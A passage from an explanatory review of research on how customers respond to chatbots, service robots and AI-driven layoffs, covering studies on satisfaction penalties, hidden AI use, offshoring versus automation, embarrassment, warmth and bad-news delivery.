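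*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough summary of the older research. It comband analyses 327 studies from January 2000 to June 2023, with almost 282,000 participants, that compared people with robots, chatbots or algorithms in marketing roles. On average, customers responded slightly worse to the machines (a correlation of −0.127). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen customer served by a person would be happier than one served by a machine about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

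Customers can evidently dislike a company's chatbot without thinking much less of the company. The correlation between being served by a chatbot rather than a person and customers' opinions was −0.237 for opinions of the agent, but only −0.060 for opinions of the company. In 100 comparisons, the person would be rated above the chatbot about 63 times, and a company using a person would be rated above one using a chatbot about 53 times.

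These averages combine the effect of the machine label with differences in service quality, because in some studies the machine gave better or worse service than the person. The small figure for companies is more striking because it includes both effects. About 70% of the studies used described scenarios instead of real encounters.

Gelbrich and colleagues' figures are too imprecise to support their further conclusion that customers eventually choose and buy from machines as if they were dealing with people. The average correlation for behaviour towards the company was −0.014, but this is based on 24 results, and the margin of error runs from about −0.12 to +0.09. A true effect as large as the one they found for customers' *intentions* towards the company, −0.120, would be at the edge of that range.

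Individual studies still disagree. Markovitch, Stough and Huang had people deal with a chatbot or a person about a holiday booking or a phone repair. According to a summary by Bhoumik and colleagues, people were less satisfied with the chatbot and less likely to recommend the service, however good the outcome was. But in *Human Versus Robot*, a field experiment with 200 people at a hotel, guests who got information from a robot were as satisfied and as willing to come back as those who got it from a person.

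The hotel had a robot and a person available at the same time, so guests could see that it had kept its staff and may have been less likely to infer that it was cutting costs. The sample of 200 people is also too small to rule out a modest penalty. If half of them dealt with the robot, an experiment of this size would miss an effect as large as the average in the meta-analysis more than half the time.

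### When the problem is the queue behind the bot

Customers' apparent dislike of chatbots may partly reflect how companies use them. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people about a recent service problem. Of those who used a chatbot, 77% to 79% waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who used a live agent. But chatbots solved 34% to 42% of the problems, while live agents solved 79% to 87%.

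A customer who chooses the bot is therefore taking a gamble. Suppose the queue for a person is ten minutes long. The bot takes two minutes and solves half of all problems, and the other customers then have to join the queue. Choosing the bot takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes, three minutes less than going straight to the queue. But half of those who choose it will spend 12 minutes and have to start again with someone new.

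Kagan and colleagues tested this choice in an experiment where participants spent real time waiting and earned a fixed sum when their request was resolved. Participants chose the two-stage option less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, even when the options were labeled Channel A and Channel B with no mention of bots or people. The researchers call this gatekeeper aversion. It came partly from a dislike of uncertain waits and partly from a dislike of being transferred.

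Before the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues also ran tests in which the two channels worked identically and differed only in their labels and pictures. They detected no dislike of the bot. This need not contradict Castelo and colleagues' results, because the two teams measured different things. Castelo's participants rated a company after it had served them, while Kagan's chose between two channels in an online task. Customers can suspect a coffee shop's motives, but an abstract channel has hardly any motives to suspect.

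When waits were long, people avoided the two-stage channel significantly more if they knew its first stage was a bot. The aversion grew slightly when research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, so experiments that only print "chatbot" on a screen may underestimate the label's effect.

These results suggest some cheap remedies that don't require a better bot or customers who like bots. More people chose the bot when they saw the average waiting time for both channels. When waits were short, it also helped if the bot said it couldn't handle a request instead of giving a wrong answer. Kagan and colleagues recommend moving customers up the queue if the bot has failed to help them.

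The evidence from generative AI in real shops is encouraging for companies, but it doesn't show whether customers mark down a machine that serves them as well as a person. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments between September 2023 and June 2024 on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Across the experiments with detailed data, customers did not return more products or give lower ratings. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were consultants to it.

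The comparison group for that chatbot had no live help before buying, so the experiment could not test whether customers prefer people to bots. It does show that any dislike of the bot did not outweigh the value of getting an answer. In another of the experiments, AI translated live chats between customers and service agents, and satisfaction rose by 5.2%. The AI there assisted the agents, so customers still had a person to talk to.

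To repeat Castelo's test with a current model, researchers would need to give all participants the same AI conversation and tell half of them that it came from a person. If the model is good enough, few of that half would doubt it. The result would show whether the half-point penalty remains after three years in which over a billion people have started to use AI, most of them by choice.

### What happens if a company hides its AI

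Luo's experiment gives companies a reason to keep quiet about a bot, but they risk customers finding out. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested how customers might react if they did. In this vignette experiment, 401 Americans read about an invented health insurer that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. Some months later in the story, the reader falls ill, the insurer pays less than expected, and the reader then learns whether AI really calculated the payment.

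| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company (out of 7) | Likelihood of renewing (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used no AI, and used none | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but used none | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it used no AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |

The insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower than the one that truthfully denied it. People also felt more betrayed by it, and in a mediation analysis that feeling accounted for part of the difference. Falsely claiming to use AI did the company no more harm than truthfully claiming to use it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that lying to hide AI use does more damage than lying to claim it.

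The insurer that lied also used AI, however, so the 1.27-point gap reflects both. An insurer that used AI and admitted it scored 2.49, 0.90 points below the honest company without AI. Lying lowered the score by only another 0.37 points, a difference close to what chance could produce in groups of about 100. It lowered the likelihood of renewing by 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

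In this story, using AI hurt the company more than concealing it did, and being honest about it barely helped. But the story is an unusually bad case for AI because it involves a sick customer, a disappointing payment and an industry that the participants already disliked. It also isn't about a service bot. People might be angrier to discover that the friendly "Emma" who had sorted out their broadband was software, or they might not care.

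Advertising the AI may not help much. *AI-focused marketing risks eroding trust, says new research* (Williams, 2025) reports on three experiments with 700 consumers and an analysis of more than 8,600 social media posts. When companies promoted their AI, people found the message exaggerated and were less inclined to use the service. Promoting staff expertise had the opposite effect. A company can avoid both problems by telling customers plainly that they are talking to a bot and what it can do for them, without boasting about it.

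The law increasingly requires at least the first part of that. Since July 2019, California has banned companies from using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A company that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable under the law. The law doesn't cover phone calls like those in Luo's experiment.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. The information must reach people by their first interaction at the latest, so a company could not comply by waiting until the end of a sales call, when Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm.

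## Do customers object to the lost jobs themselves?

Rules like Article 50 require companies to disclose that they use a bot, but not what happened to the workers it replaced. Most of the evidence on whether customers care about those workers comes from studies in which people respond to short hypothetical scenarios.

### Robots that replace staff and robots that help them

McLeay, Osburg and colleagues (2021), in *Replaced by a Robot*, asked 563 British adults to imagine a stopover on the way to a holiday, with an airline they often use. Some imagined checking in and others visiting a duty-free shop. Participants were randomly assigned to read that only human staff worked there, that a humanoid robot assisted the staff, or that the robot had replaced them entirely. They then rated the company on seven-point scales. The table compares the two companies with robots to the one with only human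 staff.

| Robot's role | How innovative the company seemed | How ethical it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Assists the staff | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| Replaces the staff | +0.25 | −0.30 |

Only the differences in the second row were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. McLeay and colleagues conclude that replacing staff damages a company's ethical reputation and that using robots to help staff is safer.

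To isolate the effect of replacing staff, however, we have to compare the two robot groups, which differ by only 0.07 points. The researchers don't report a test of that difference. It could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the −0.30 was about 0.24 points either way, and a comparison of the two robot groups would have a similar one. Taken at face value, about three quarters of the drop in ethical ratings occurred even when the robot only assisted.

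Participants may have assumed that a robot that helps staff now will replace them later, in which case some of the −0.23 is also a replacement effect. They may also have worried about their privacy or found the robot cold. A robot working alone also leaves customers with no employee to ask for help, so even a large gap between the two robots would not have measured only their reaction to the lost jobs.

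Replacing staff had even smaller effects on the service people expected. It made the company seem more innovative, which raised their expectations, and less ethical, which lowered them. Among participants who were very open to change, these two effects almost cancelled out in the duty-free shop, at +0.070 and −0.074 points. At check-in, the ethical effect was −0.084, with no clear gain from innovation. McLeay and colleagues tell companies that the ethical harm "substantially outweighs" the benefit, but these figures don't support such a strong warning.

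The participants were also unusual. The published profile lists no household income below about £60,000, and 87% had no previous experience with AI.

In a second experiment, 400 people imagined a restaurant or an insurance agency where a machine had replaced the staff. Half saw a humanoid robot and half saw a self-service machine with the same abilities. People thought the humanoid was a worse fit for a company that was both innovative and responsible. Both machines had taken the same jobs, so the number of jobs lost can't explain the difference. The humanoid may remind people more vividly of the worker it replaced, or they may find it eerie. The type of machine had no direct effect on whether people intended to use the company.

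### Why offshoring offends people more

People who lose nothing from a layoff may still hold it against the company. Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, call their explanation a social contract account. They argue that people expect companies to support the members of their society, and that dismissing a large group of workers at once breaks that expectation. Customers can resent this even if they don't expect worse service, so it is separate from the cost-cutting inference.

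To test whether people object to the lost jobs themselves, the researchers compared reasons for layoffs, mainly automation and offshoring (moving work to another country). A worker in Illinois loses the same wages whether the job goes to a robot or to a factory in Vietnam. If people only felt sorry for the worker, they should mind both equally.

In fact, they reacted more negatively to offshoring. Granulo and colleagues draw on three kinds of evidence:

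- nine experiments with 5,568 participants
- 29,045 public responses to layoffs in a large online community, which Brand University's *Research Success* (2025) identifies as Reddit
- 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union.

Offshoring also drew a stronger backlash than internal restructuring or outsourcing to another firm, according to Knowledge at Wharton, an online magazine from the business school where one of the researchers, Stefano Puntoni, teaches.

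Consumers reacted more strongly to offshoring when it affected workers in their own country, when the company was domestic, and when most of its customers were domestic. Sympathy for compatriots could explain the first result even if people don't believe in a social contract. It explains the other two less well, because the same workers lose the same jobs whoever owns the company and wherever its customers live. People seem to think a company from their own country owes its workers more than a foreign company does.

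Puntoni calls collective layoffs in general "clearly a violation" of the same contract, so layoffs caused by automation would violate it too. But people seem to judge automation less harshly than offshoring. Knowledge at Wharton suggests that they see automating a plant as "inevitable, or at least excusable", and offshoring as a deliberate choice of profit over people. This is plausible, though automation is usually a deliberate choice too.

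Many companies moved their call centres abroad long ago, so a new bot may replace workers in the Philippines rather than in Britain. If the results for offshoring carry over to automation, British customers would mind this less than the loss of British jobs, and the company might face little replacement effect at home. This is only an extrapolation, because Granulo and colleagues varied the workers' country for offshoring but not for automation.

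These results rank the reasons, but a company can't tell from a ranking alone how much automation will hurt it. Automation could be far less offensive than offshoring and still do serious damage, or only slightly less offensive with both doing little damage.

### Would people rather see a worker replaced by a person or a robot?

Earlier studies seem to point the other way. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people generally prefer workers to be replaced by other people rather than by robots. It included 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

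*Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (Boston University, 2019) describes a study in which some participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Others imagined that they were the employee about to lose the job. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% of those who only read about the firm preferred a human replacement, but only 40% did when their own job was at stake. Those readers also felt more anger, frustration and sadness when a robot took the job than when a person did, while participants who imagined losing their own job felt worse about being replaced by a person.

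The researchers attribute the reversal to self-esteem. People compare themselves with other people more than with machines, so losing a job to a colleague, which suggests that the colleague is better, feels more personal than losing it to a robot. This difference also appeared when the human replacement relied on AI. But participants saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. The same pattern held among people who had recently lost their jobs.

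A customer who reads about a company's layoffs is normally an observer, so the 67% is the relevant figure. But people were choosing between two unwelcome options, and some may have had only a slight preference. They were also choosing what should happen to the worker, not rating the company.

The social contract could explain why observers prefer a human replacement to a robot but mind offshoring, which also gives the work to people, more than automation. A firm that replaces one local worker with another still supports somebody in the community. A firm that brings in a robot supports one person fewer, and a firm that moves the job abroad supports one fewer and pays the wage to someone outside. If this is right, people should mind automation more than local replacement but less than offshoring. The two sets of results fit this order, though a direct test would compare all three options in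 one experiment.

### Is AI a worse reason for a layoff than any other?

Customers could disapprove of an AI layoff because people lost their jobs or because the company replaced them with AI. To separate the two, a researcher could describe three companies with identical service and ask people to rate each one. Suppose they give 5.0 out of 7 to a company that kept its staff, 4.4 to one that cut jobs because orders fell, and 4.3 to one that cut the same number of jobs because of AI. The replacement effect would be 0.7 points, of which 0.6 would come from dislike of layoffs in general and only 0.1 from AI.

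Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 name AI as the reason for layoffs and compare it with other reasons. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes experiments that compare replacement by AI with replacement by a human, but they measure how the replaced people behave, not what customers think of the employer. Those replaced by a human donated an average of $10.30 to charity, compared with $7.19 for those replaced by AI. A more relevant study may be coming, since Granulo's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a project with Fuchs and Puntoni on whether consumers are more accepting of job losses and other harms when they result from new technology.

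The best available comparison comes from a much older study, *When are Layoffs Acceptable?* (Charness and Levine, 2000), which surveyed random households by phone in Vancouver, Toronto and Silicon Valley in 1997 and early 1998. Each person rated the fairness of two or three layoffs from 0 (very unfair) to 3 (completely fair), and different people rated the layoffs due to new technology and those due to falling demand. Canadians gave the technology layoffs an average of 1.57 and the demand layoffs 1.71. In Silicon Valley, the averages were 1.71 for technology and 1.58 for demand. Neither difference was statistically significant.

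This result is surprisingly favorable to technology, because the company with falling demand was struggling to survive. Charness and Levine had expected people to judge a company more harshly if it had become more productive and could afford to keep its staff. They suggest that people may have assumed the more productive company needed the technology to keep up with its rivals.

How the company treated the staff mattered far more than the reason. In the harsh version, workers got two weeks' warning, and the company had never laid off people like them before. In the gentle one, they knew that layoffs were likely and had four paid weeks to look for another job in the company. Those who found none got severance pay and help with their job search. These are the averages from Silicon Valley:

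| Reason for the layoffs | Harsh treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Falling demand | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| New technology | 1.03 | 2.30 |
| Employees' own suggestions for working more efficiently | 0.96 | 1.82 |

Gentle treatment raised the rating of layoffs caused by technology by 1.27 points, about ten times the average difference in ratings between those layoffs and layoffs caused by falling demand. The gain in Canada was 1.32 points.

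Most of the effect of gentle treatment seems to come from severance pay. In a small follow-up with commuters, layoffs due to technology scored about 2.3 when staff got the full gentle treatment, 2.0 when they got severance pay but no other help, and 1.4 when they knew layoffs were likely but got no severance pay. Each group had only 30 people, so the difference between 2.0 and 2.3 may be due to chance.

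People also cared whether the chief executive made a sacrifice. In Silicon Valley, layoffs scored 1.48 if the chief executive turned down a bonus and 1.00 if the question did not mention one. A record bonus lowered the score only to 0.90. The researchers suspect that people were used to such bonuses.

McLeay and colleagues recommend moving replaced staff to other roles and telling customers about it. Their experiments did not test this, and the older survey gives a reason to doubt it. In Silicon Valley, a gentle layoff scored 2.12, while a company that promised to avoid layoffs scored 2.01 when many staff would need retraining and some might have to move to another city. People evidently don't always think better of a company for offering staff other jobs, particularly if staff might have to move.

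Charness and Levine asked whether layoffs were fair to employees, not whether customers would think less of the company. Their respondents were also judging the technology of the 1990s. Attitudes to AI may well be worse, since many Americans now expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Still, the survey suggests that automation layoffs are unpopular mainly because they are layoffs, and that a company can do a good deal to make them less unpopular.

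The comparison may come out differently in other countries. Shetty's *Job Loss due to Automation Technologies* reports that Americans in a 2018 study by Jennifer Kim judged job losses from automation fairer than those from outsourcing. When Shetty repeated the study with younger workers in India's IT industry, they judged all the job losses unfair, whatever the motive. Indian IT firms do much of the work that American companies outsource, which may explain why these workers didn't single out outsourcing for blame.

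### Lower prices and fewer lost jobs

Most Americans in Just Capital's survey wanted companies to spend some of their profits from AI on lower prices. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such benefits make automation seem fairer. About 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a firm introducing new computer-based technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. A second read that the technology would also create some jobs and might lower prices. A third saw four tables with figures for jobs, wages and prices.

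People thought the firm's decision was fairest when they read about the benefits in vague terms, less fair when they saw figures, and least fair when they heard only about the costs. The researchers suggest that people who read the vague description imagined larger gains. Companies might therefore be tempted to stay vague, but that would disappoint customers who later looked for the lower prices.

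The tables also give some of the clearest evidence that lost jobs matter in themselves. Magistro and colleagues varied each figure at random, so they could estimate the effect of job losses while holding prices and wages constant. People thought automation was fairer when fewer workers lost their jobs. It made no difference whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines.

But prices mattered most. When they fell by 20% to 50%, people were much more likely to call the decision fair. Few companies could cut prices that much by automating customer service. The invented retailer gains $2 million on sales of $100 million, so it could cut prices by only 2%. The experiment doesn't show whether so small a cut would make the decision seem any fairer.

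A lower price could also have raised the rating for two different reasons. Participants may have thought that the benefit to consumers justified the harm to workers, which is a moral judgement, or they may just have liked the idea of cheaper smartphones, which is closer to self-interest.

### When companies blame AI

Companies now cite AI much more often when they cut jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers cited AI for 55,000 job cuts, or 4.5% of the total, Fortune (2026) reported. In June 2026 the share was 31%, according to Forkast. That figure covers a single month, which may be unusual, but the increase is large.

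Some of these companies may be using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Fortune reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to hide problems such as having hired too many people. Investors may prefer a company that is adopting new technology to one that misjudged demand.

Customers may not share that preference. In the 1990s survey, respondents found new technology about as acceptable a reason for job cuts as falling demand, so a company would have gained little public sympathy by citing one instead of the other. If customers also suspect that AI is a pretext, the company could look dishonest as well as harsh. But a company that moves jobs abroad and blames AI might avoid some of the anger at offshoring, at least until the real reason becomes known.

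Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that advisers tell chief executives not to turn layoffs into "an AI victory lap", because a message that pleases investors can feel callous to the remaining staff. They also recommend explaining how jobs will change long before any cuts, so that employees can adapt. This advice is professional judgement rather than experimental evidence, and it is mostly about employees. But early warning was part of the gentle treatment that people rated much more highly in Charness and Levine's survey.

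### Do people mean what they say about layoffs?

Anyone who reads a vignette about a company that sacked 200 people, and is then asked about the company's ethics, can guess that disapproval will sound decent, and loses nothing by expressing it. This is a serious problem for the replacement effect, which depends more on moral judgement than the quality gap does.

If the wish to sound decent lowers the rating of every company that lays people off, it will exaggerate the difference between a company with layoffs and one without. It should largely cancel out when researchers compare two kinds of layoff, as long as each participant reads about only one. In vignette studies, the finding that people mind offshoring more than automation is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much they mind either.

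On Reddit, where people discuss layoffs without a researcher asking them to, Puntoni and his co-authors also found significantly more negative conversations about layoffs due to offshoring than about those due to automation. The real layoffs may have differed in other ways, such as the number of jobs cut or how well known the company was, which the experiments could control. But the experiments and the Reddit data have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the ranking more credible.

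Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Downsize This! Social Reactions to Mass Dismissals on Twitter*, studied reactions to job cuts in general. They matched large restructurings announced in Britain between 2013 and 2018 with tweets that named the company around the same time. Job cuts drew a strongly negative response, four times as large as the positive response to announcements of new jobs. A company that replaces 500 service staff and hires 500 engineers should therefore not expect praise for the hiring to offset criticism of the cuts.

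These posts clearly show that people express disapproval even when no survey asks them to. But people who post about layoffs are probably angrier than those who don't, and many may never have bought anything from the company. Some may be its former employees. Tweeting also takes almost as little effort as answering a survey, so the posts don't show that people would give anything up to act on their disapproval.

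Bassanini and colleagues also found that companies tended to lose significant market value when reactions were negative. Investors may have feared that customers would leave, but they may equally have taken the job cuts as a sign that business was bad, and bad business would also have made the news more upsetting. Sales are a more direct measure of how customers respond. *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs* (Landsman and Stremersch, 2020) found that sales were lower after 205 layoff announcements in the car industry, though carmakers often lay people off because sales are already falling.

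## In which services is the penalty largest, and where does it vanish?

The same machine can put customers off in one situation and attract them in another, which an average penalty conceals. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, showed 407 people a photo of a pharmacy and asked how likely they were to collect antibiotics there instead of going elsewhere. At random, the photo showed either a person or Pepper, the robot model from Castelo's coffee shop. The antibiotics were for an ear infection or a sexually transmitted disease. People answered on a seven-point scale:

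| Reason for the antibiotics | Person in the pharmacy | Robot in the pharmacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear infection | 5.94 | 5.24 | −0.70 |
| Sexually transmitted disease | 5.15 | 5.48 | +0.33 |

The robot hurt the pharmacy when the illness was an ear infection, by more than the roughly half a point that Castelo's online experiment implies, but helped it when the illness was the other one. The robot was identical in both cases, so a general dislike of machines can't explain the reversal.

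### When customers fear being judged

Participants also rated how much they worried that others would think badly of them. With the embarrassing prescription, this worry averaged 4.10 in front of a person and 2.77 in front of the robot. With the ear infection, it averaged close to 2 in both cases.

People also behaved this way when they had to fetch a real product. In a laboratory study, 98 students chose whether to ask for a free sample from a person in one room or a robot in another. Among those assigned whichever they found most embarrassing of haemorrhoid cream, a sex toy and a chlamydia test, 75% chose the robot. Among those assigned something harmless, such as hand cream, 32% did. Curiosity about robots can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups. But the student who played the human was told to speak in a monotone and keep a neutral face, which made the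 comparison fairer but removed the tact a good pharmacist uses to put people at ease.

The field evidence is weaker. Holthöwer and van Doorn showed 11,815 British Facebook users adverts for an online chat about body fat. When the advert mentioned obesity, 1.26% clicked on the version with a robot adviser and 0.74% on the version with a human one. When it mentioned fitness, the figures were 0.93% and 0.73%, a difference that could be chance. If each of the four adverts reached about 3,000 people, the robot got roughly 37 clicks and the human 22 for obesity, compared with 27 and 22 for fitness. These numbers are too small to show that the robot's advantage was larger for the more embarrassing topic.

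Customers' own mistakes can be embarrassing too. In another vignette, a restaurant host turned customers away and suggested a second restaurant with the same owners. Customers who had forgotten to book were slightly more willing to go to the second restaurant when the host was a robot rather than a human (3.77 against 3.50 out of 7). When they were turned away because the restaurant was full, the type of host made no clear difference.

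A robot can lose this advantage by looking too human. In a version of the pharmacy experiment with 703 people, intentions to collect the embarrassing medicine averaged 5.56 with a machine-like robot and 5.15 with a very lifelike one. People felt more judged by the lifelike robot. In another experiment that included a human, intentions averaged 6.03 with the machine-like robot, 5.75 with the human and 5.58 with the lifelike robot.

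All these encounters were first meetings with nobody else present. In a real pharmacy, customers might be more embarrassed by the people queuing behind them than by whoever is at the counter.

### When customers want warmth

A machine that can't look down on customers can't be fond of them either. Bhoumik and colleagues tested how much this matters in four vignette experiments about businesses where robots and staff work side by side. In the restaurant version, some participants read that robots welcomed guests, smiled and chatted about their tastes, while staff took orders, brought the food and ran the till. For the others, robots and staff swapped jobs. These are the average attitudes to each business out of 7:

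| Business | Robots do the welcoming | Staff do the welcoming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 3.58 | 4.11 | −0.53 |
| Hotel | 3.88 | 4.93 | −1.05 |
| Small coffee company (invented) | 3.33 | 4.28 | −0.95 |
| Large coffee company (invented) | 3.68 | 3.91 | −0.23 |
| Local coffee shop that the participant knew | 3.69 | 5.27 | −1.58 |
| Costa Coffee | 3.52 | 3.67 | −0.15 |

The differences for the two large coffee companies could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. No participant rated a business without robots, so these figures show only how much the choice of task matters, not the whole customer penalty.

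Because robots and staff swapped jobs, people may have disliked being welcomed by a robot, or they may have disliked seeing staff left with the trays and the till. The second reaction would resemble a replacement effect, even though nobody in the story was dismissed. A third version of the story, in which staff did everything except the welcoming and still had time to talk to guests, would help separate the two reactions.

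Bhoumik and colleagues argue that customers find it unethical to give a machine the caring part of the job. Their hotel experiment supports this, as the hotel's ethical rating fell from 4.66 to 3.80 when robots did the caring. But the ethical rating of invented coffee companies fell by only 0.17 points, which was not quite statistically significant. For real coffee shops it fell by 0.12 points, which could easily be chance, although attitudes to the shops fell by 0.87 on average. Ethics can hardly be the main reason attitudes fell. People may enjoy a coffee shop less when a robot greets them.

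Costa also avoided the penalty for using a robot in a warm role. The researchers suggest that people expect large companies to put efficiency first. Another possible explanation is that Costa had little warmth to lose, since its rating was already low when staff did the welcoming. The local shop, which participants had chosen themselves, started 1.6 points higher and fell almost to Costa's level when robots took over the greeting. A small business that competes on friendliness may therefore risk much more than a chain by automating its front desk.

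Empathy matters more in medicine than in welcoming guests. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised in a review by Bhoumik and colleagues, people felt no worse after a highly personalised medical consultation with an AI than after one with a doctor, but they still preferred the doctor for the next appointment because they saw doctors as more empathetic. The same review includes experiments by Granulo and colleagues in which people preferred human work for things with symbolic value, such as a tattoo.

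### When the news is good or bad

Customers also look for kindness or selfishness in an offer. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared offers from an AI with the same offers from a person. When an offer was worse than expected, such as a ride home at three times the price of the ride out, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI, but they responded more favourably to a person when the offer was better than expected.

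Customers blame an AI less than a person for tripling a price, and give it less credit for cutting one. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as neither greedy nor generous, while a person who triples the price seems to be taking advantage and one who cuts it seems to be doing the customer a favour. Robots that looked more human got more credit for a good offer, because people thought they had stronger intentions.

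Garvey and colleagues advise companies to let AI deliver other bad news, including cancellations, delays and stockouts. This may go too far. Someone whose flight has been cancelled needs another flight, and if a bot delivers the news calmly but can't rebook the passenger, its lack of greed won't make up for the worse service. The researchers also raise an ethical problem with their own advice, since a company could use AI to get customers to accept offers they would otherwise refuse.

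Some services decide whether to accept a customer, such as for a loan or a membership. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports ten studies of such decisions, with more than 5,000 participants. People accepted by an algorithm rated the company lower than people accepted by an employee. Among rejected applicants, the difference was much smaller or absent. Managers had expected the opposite and worried mainly about how customers would react to being rejected by an algorithm.

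Accepted applicants like to think they earned their acceptance. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, this is easier when a person has chosen them, while an algorithm seems to treat them as just another number. Rejected applicants blame the decision-maker either way, so it matters little whether a person or an algorithm rejected them.

If this is right, the penalty depends on how often a company approves applications. A lender that approves nine applications in ten slightly disappoints those nine customers by automating the decision, while one that approves one in ten disappoints only one. Both could limit the damage by having an algorithm send the rejections while staff handle the approvals.

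However, Yalcin Williams and Puntoni report that in one of the ten studies, having a human merely monitor the algorithm did not improve customers' reactions. People responded well only when the human took an active part in the evaluation. A cheaper remedy is to make the algorithm seem more human. Basiouny (2023), in *How do customers feel about algorithms?*, describes a study in which a country club accepted every applicant. Applicants liked the club about as much when the decision came from a cartoon algorithm called Sam as when it came from a real person called Sam. They liked the club less when the decision came from a plain bot. A pharmacy should be wary of doing this, because the lifelike robot hurt sales of embarrassing medicine in Holthöwer and van Doorn's vignettes.

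The two teams agree about good news but disagree about bad news. Garvey's participants preferred to get bad news from an AI, while Yalcin's rejected applicants hardly cared whether an AI or a person had decided. Chao and Choi's *When AI Is the Bearer of Bad News* supports Garvey, reporting that people accept bad news more readily when an AI made the decision. The results may differ because a high price benefits the seller, so customers have reason to suspect greed, while an employee who turns down a membership application gains nothing obvious from it. An AI's supposed lack of greed would then make a high price easier to accept, but not a rejection.

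Feedback seems to follow the same pattern. In a 2026 summary of a dissertation on service robots, Holthöwer writes that criticism feels less threatening from a robot than from a person, but praise from a robot also means less. The robot's praise means more when it compares customers with others like them. For example, a fitness robot could tell people they had improved faster than most beginners.

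People can also be more lenient about a machine's mistakes, as Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found in their study of the Fiat Chrysler recall. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) adds that consumers responded less negatively to a harmful error if technology had supervised the algorithm. A company might therefore gain little by promising that a human had supervised it.

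### When customers distrust people's motives

Customers may prefer AI in a job where they expect people to cheat. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people read about companies that had promised to behave ethically, for example by keeping forced labour out of their supply chain. Either an AI or a human executive checked that the company kept its promise. In the first four experiments, participants rated out of 7 how likely they were to buy from the company.

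| Product | Executive checks | AI checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes (259 people) | 4.53 | 4.88 | +0.35 |
| Milk (203 people) | 4.64 | 5.14 | +0.50 |
| T-shirts (193 people) | 4.48 | 4.86 | +0.38 |
| Banking (299 people) | 4.21 | 5.24 | +1.03 |

The banking score isn't quite comparable with the others because it also includes how appropriate people found the checker's actions. In that experiment, participants suspected the executive of hidden motives far more than they suspected the AI (4.36 versus 3.02).

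However, the human was at a serious disadvantage in these stories. Participants read that the company's executives earned more when profits were higher, which gives an executive a reason to overlook a cheap but abusive supplier, while Evalu8 had no salary. An independent inspector with a fixed wage would be a fairer comparison, and might have done as well as the AI.

The fourth experiment, with 601 people and another shoe company, was meant to show that suspicion of motives causes the difference. Some participants learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If the AI's advantage comes from its apparent lack of selfish motives, this news should have removed most of it. The news lowered both ratings by more than a point, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead, the same as without it. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the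 human more, even after the news. The explanation could therefore still be right, but this experiment doesn't confirm it.

In the final experiment, 302 Americans used a slider to show whether a human called Everett (0) or an AI called Evalu8 (100) would lead to more ethical outcomes. This time the story did not mention executives. When the job was to enforce rules the company had already adopted, the average was 46.9, close enough to 50 to show no preference. When the job was to decide the rules, the average was 34.5, a clear preference for the human. The AI had been ahead when it was compared with a well-paid executive. The experiments used different questions, but the contrast suggests that much of the AI's lead came from distrust of executives.

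Customers never deal with Evalu8, and nobody in the stories loses a job to it. But the results show that AI can improve a company's image when it does work that people don't trust the company's managers to do.

### What the cases have in common, and one that doesn't fit

Most of these results follow from people assuming that a machine has no feelings about them and nothing to gain from them. The penalty for the AI label is therefore largest where customers want to feel cared for or chosen, as when they are welcomed or praised. It can reverse where they are embarrassed or expect to be cheated, because they don't expect a machine to look down on them or exploit them.

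The health insurer in Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's experiment doesn't fit this idea. People thought less of the insurer when it openly used AI, even though its low payment to a sick customer was bad news about money, like the expensive ride home, and so should have been easier to accept from an AI.

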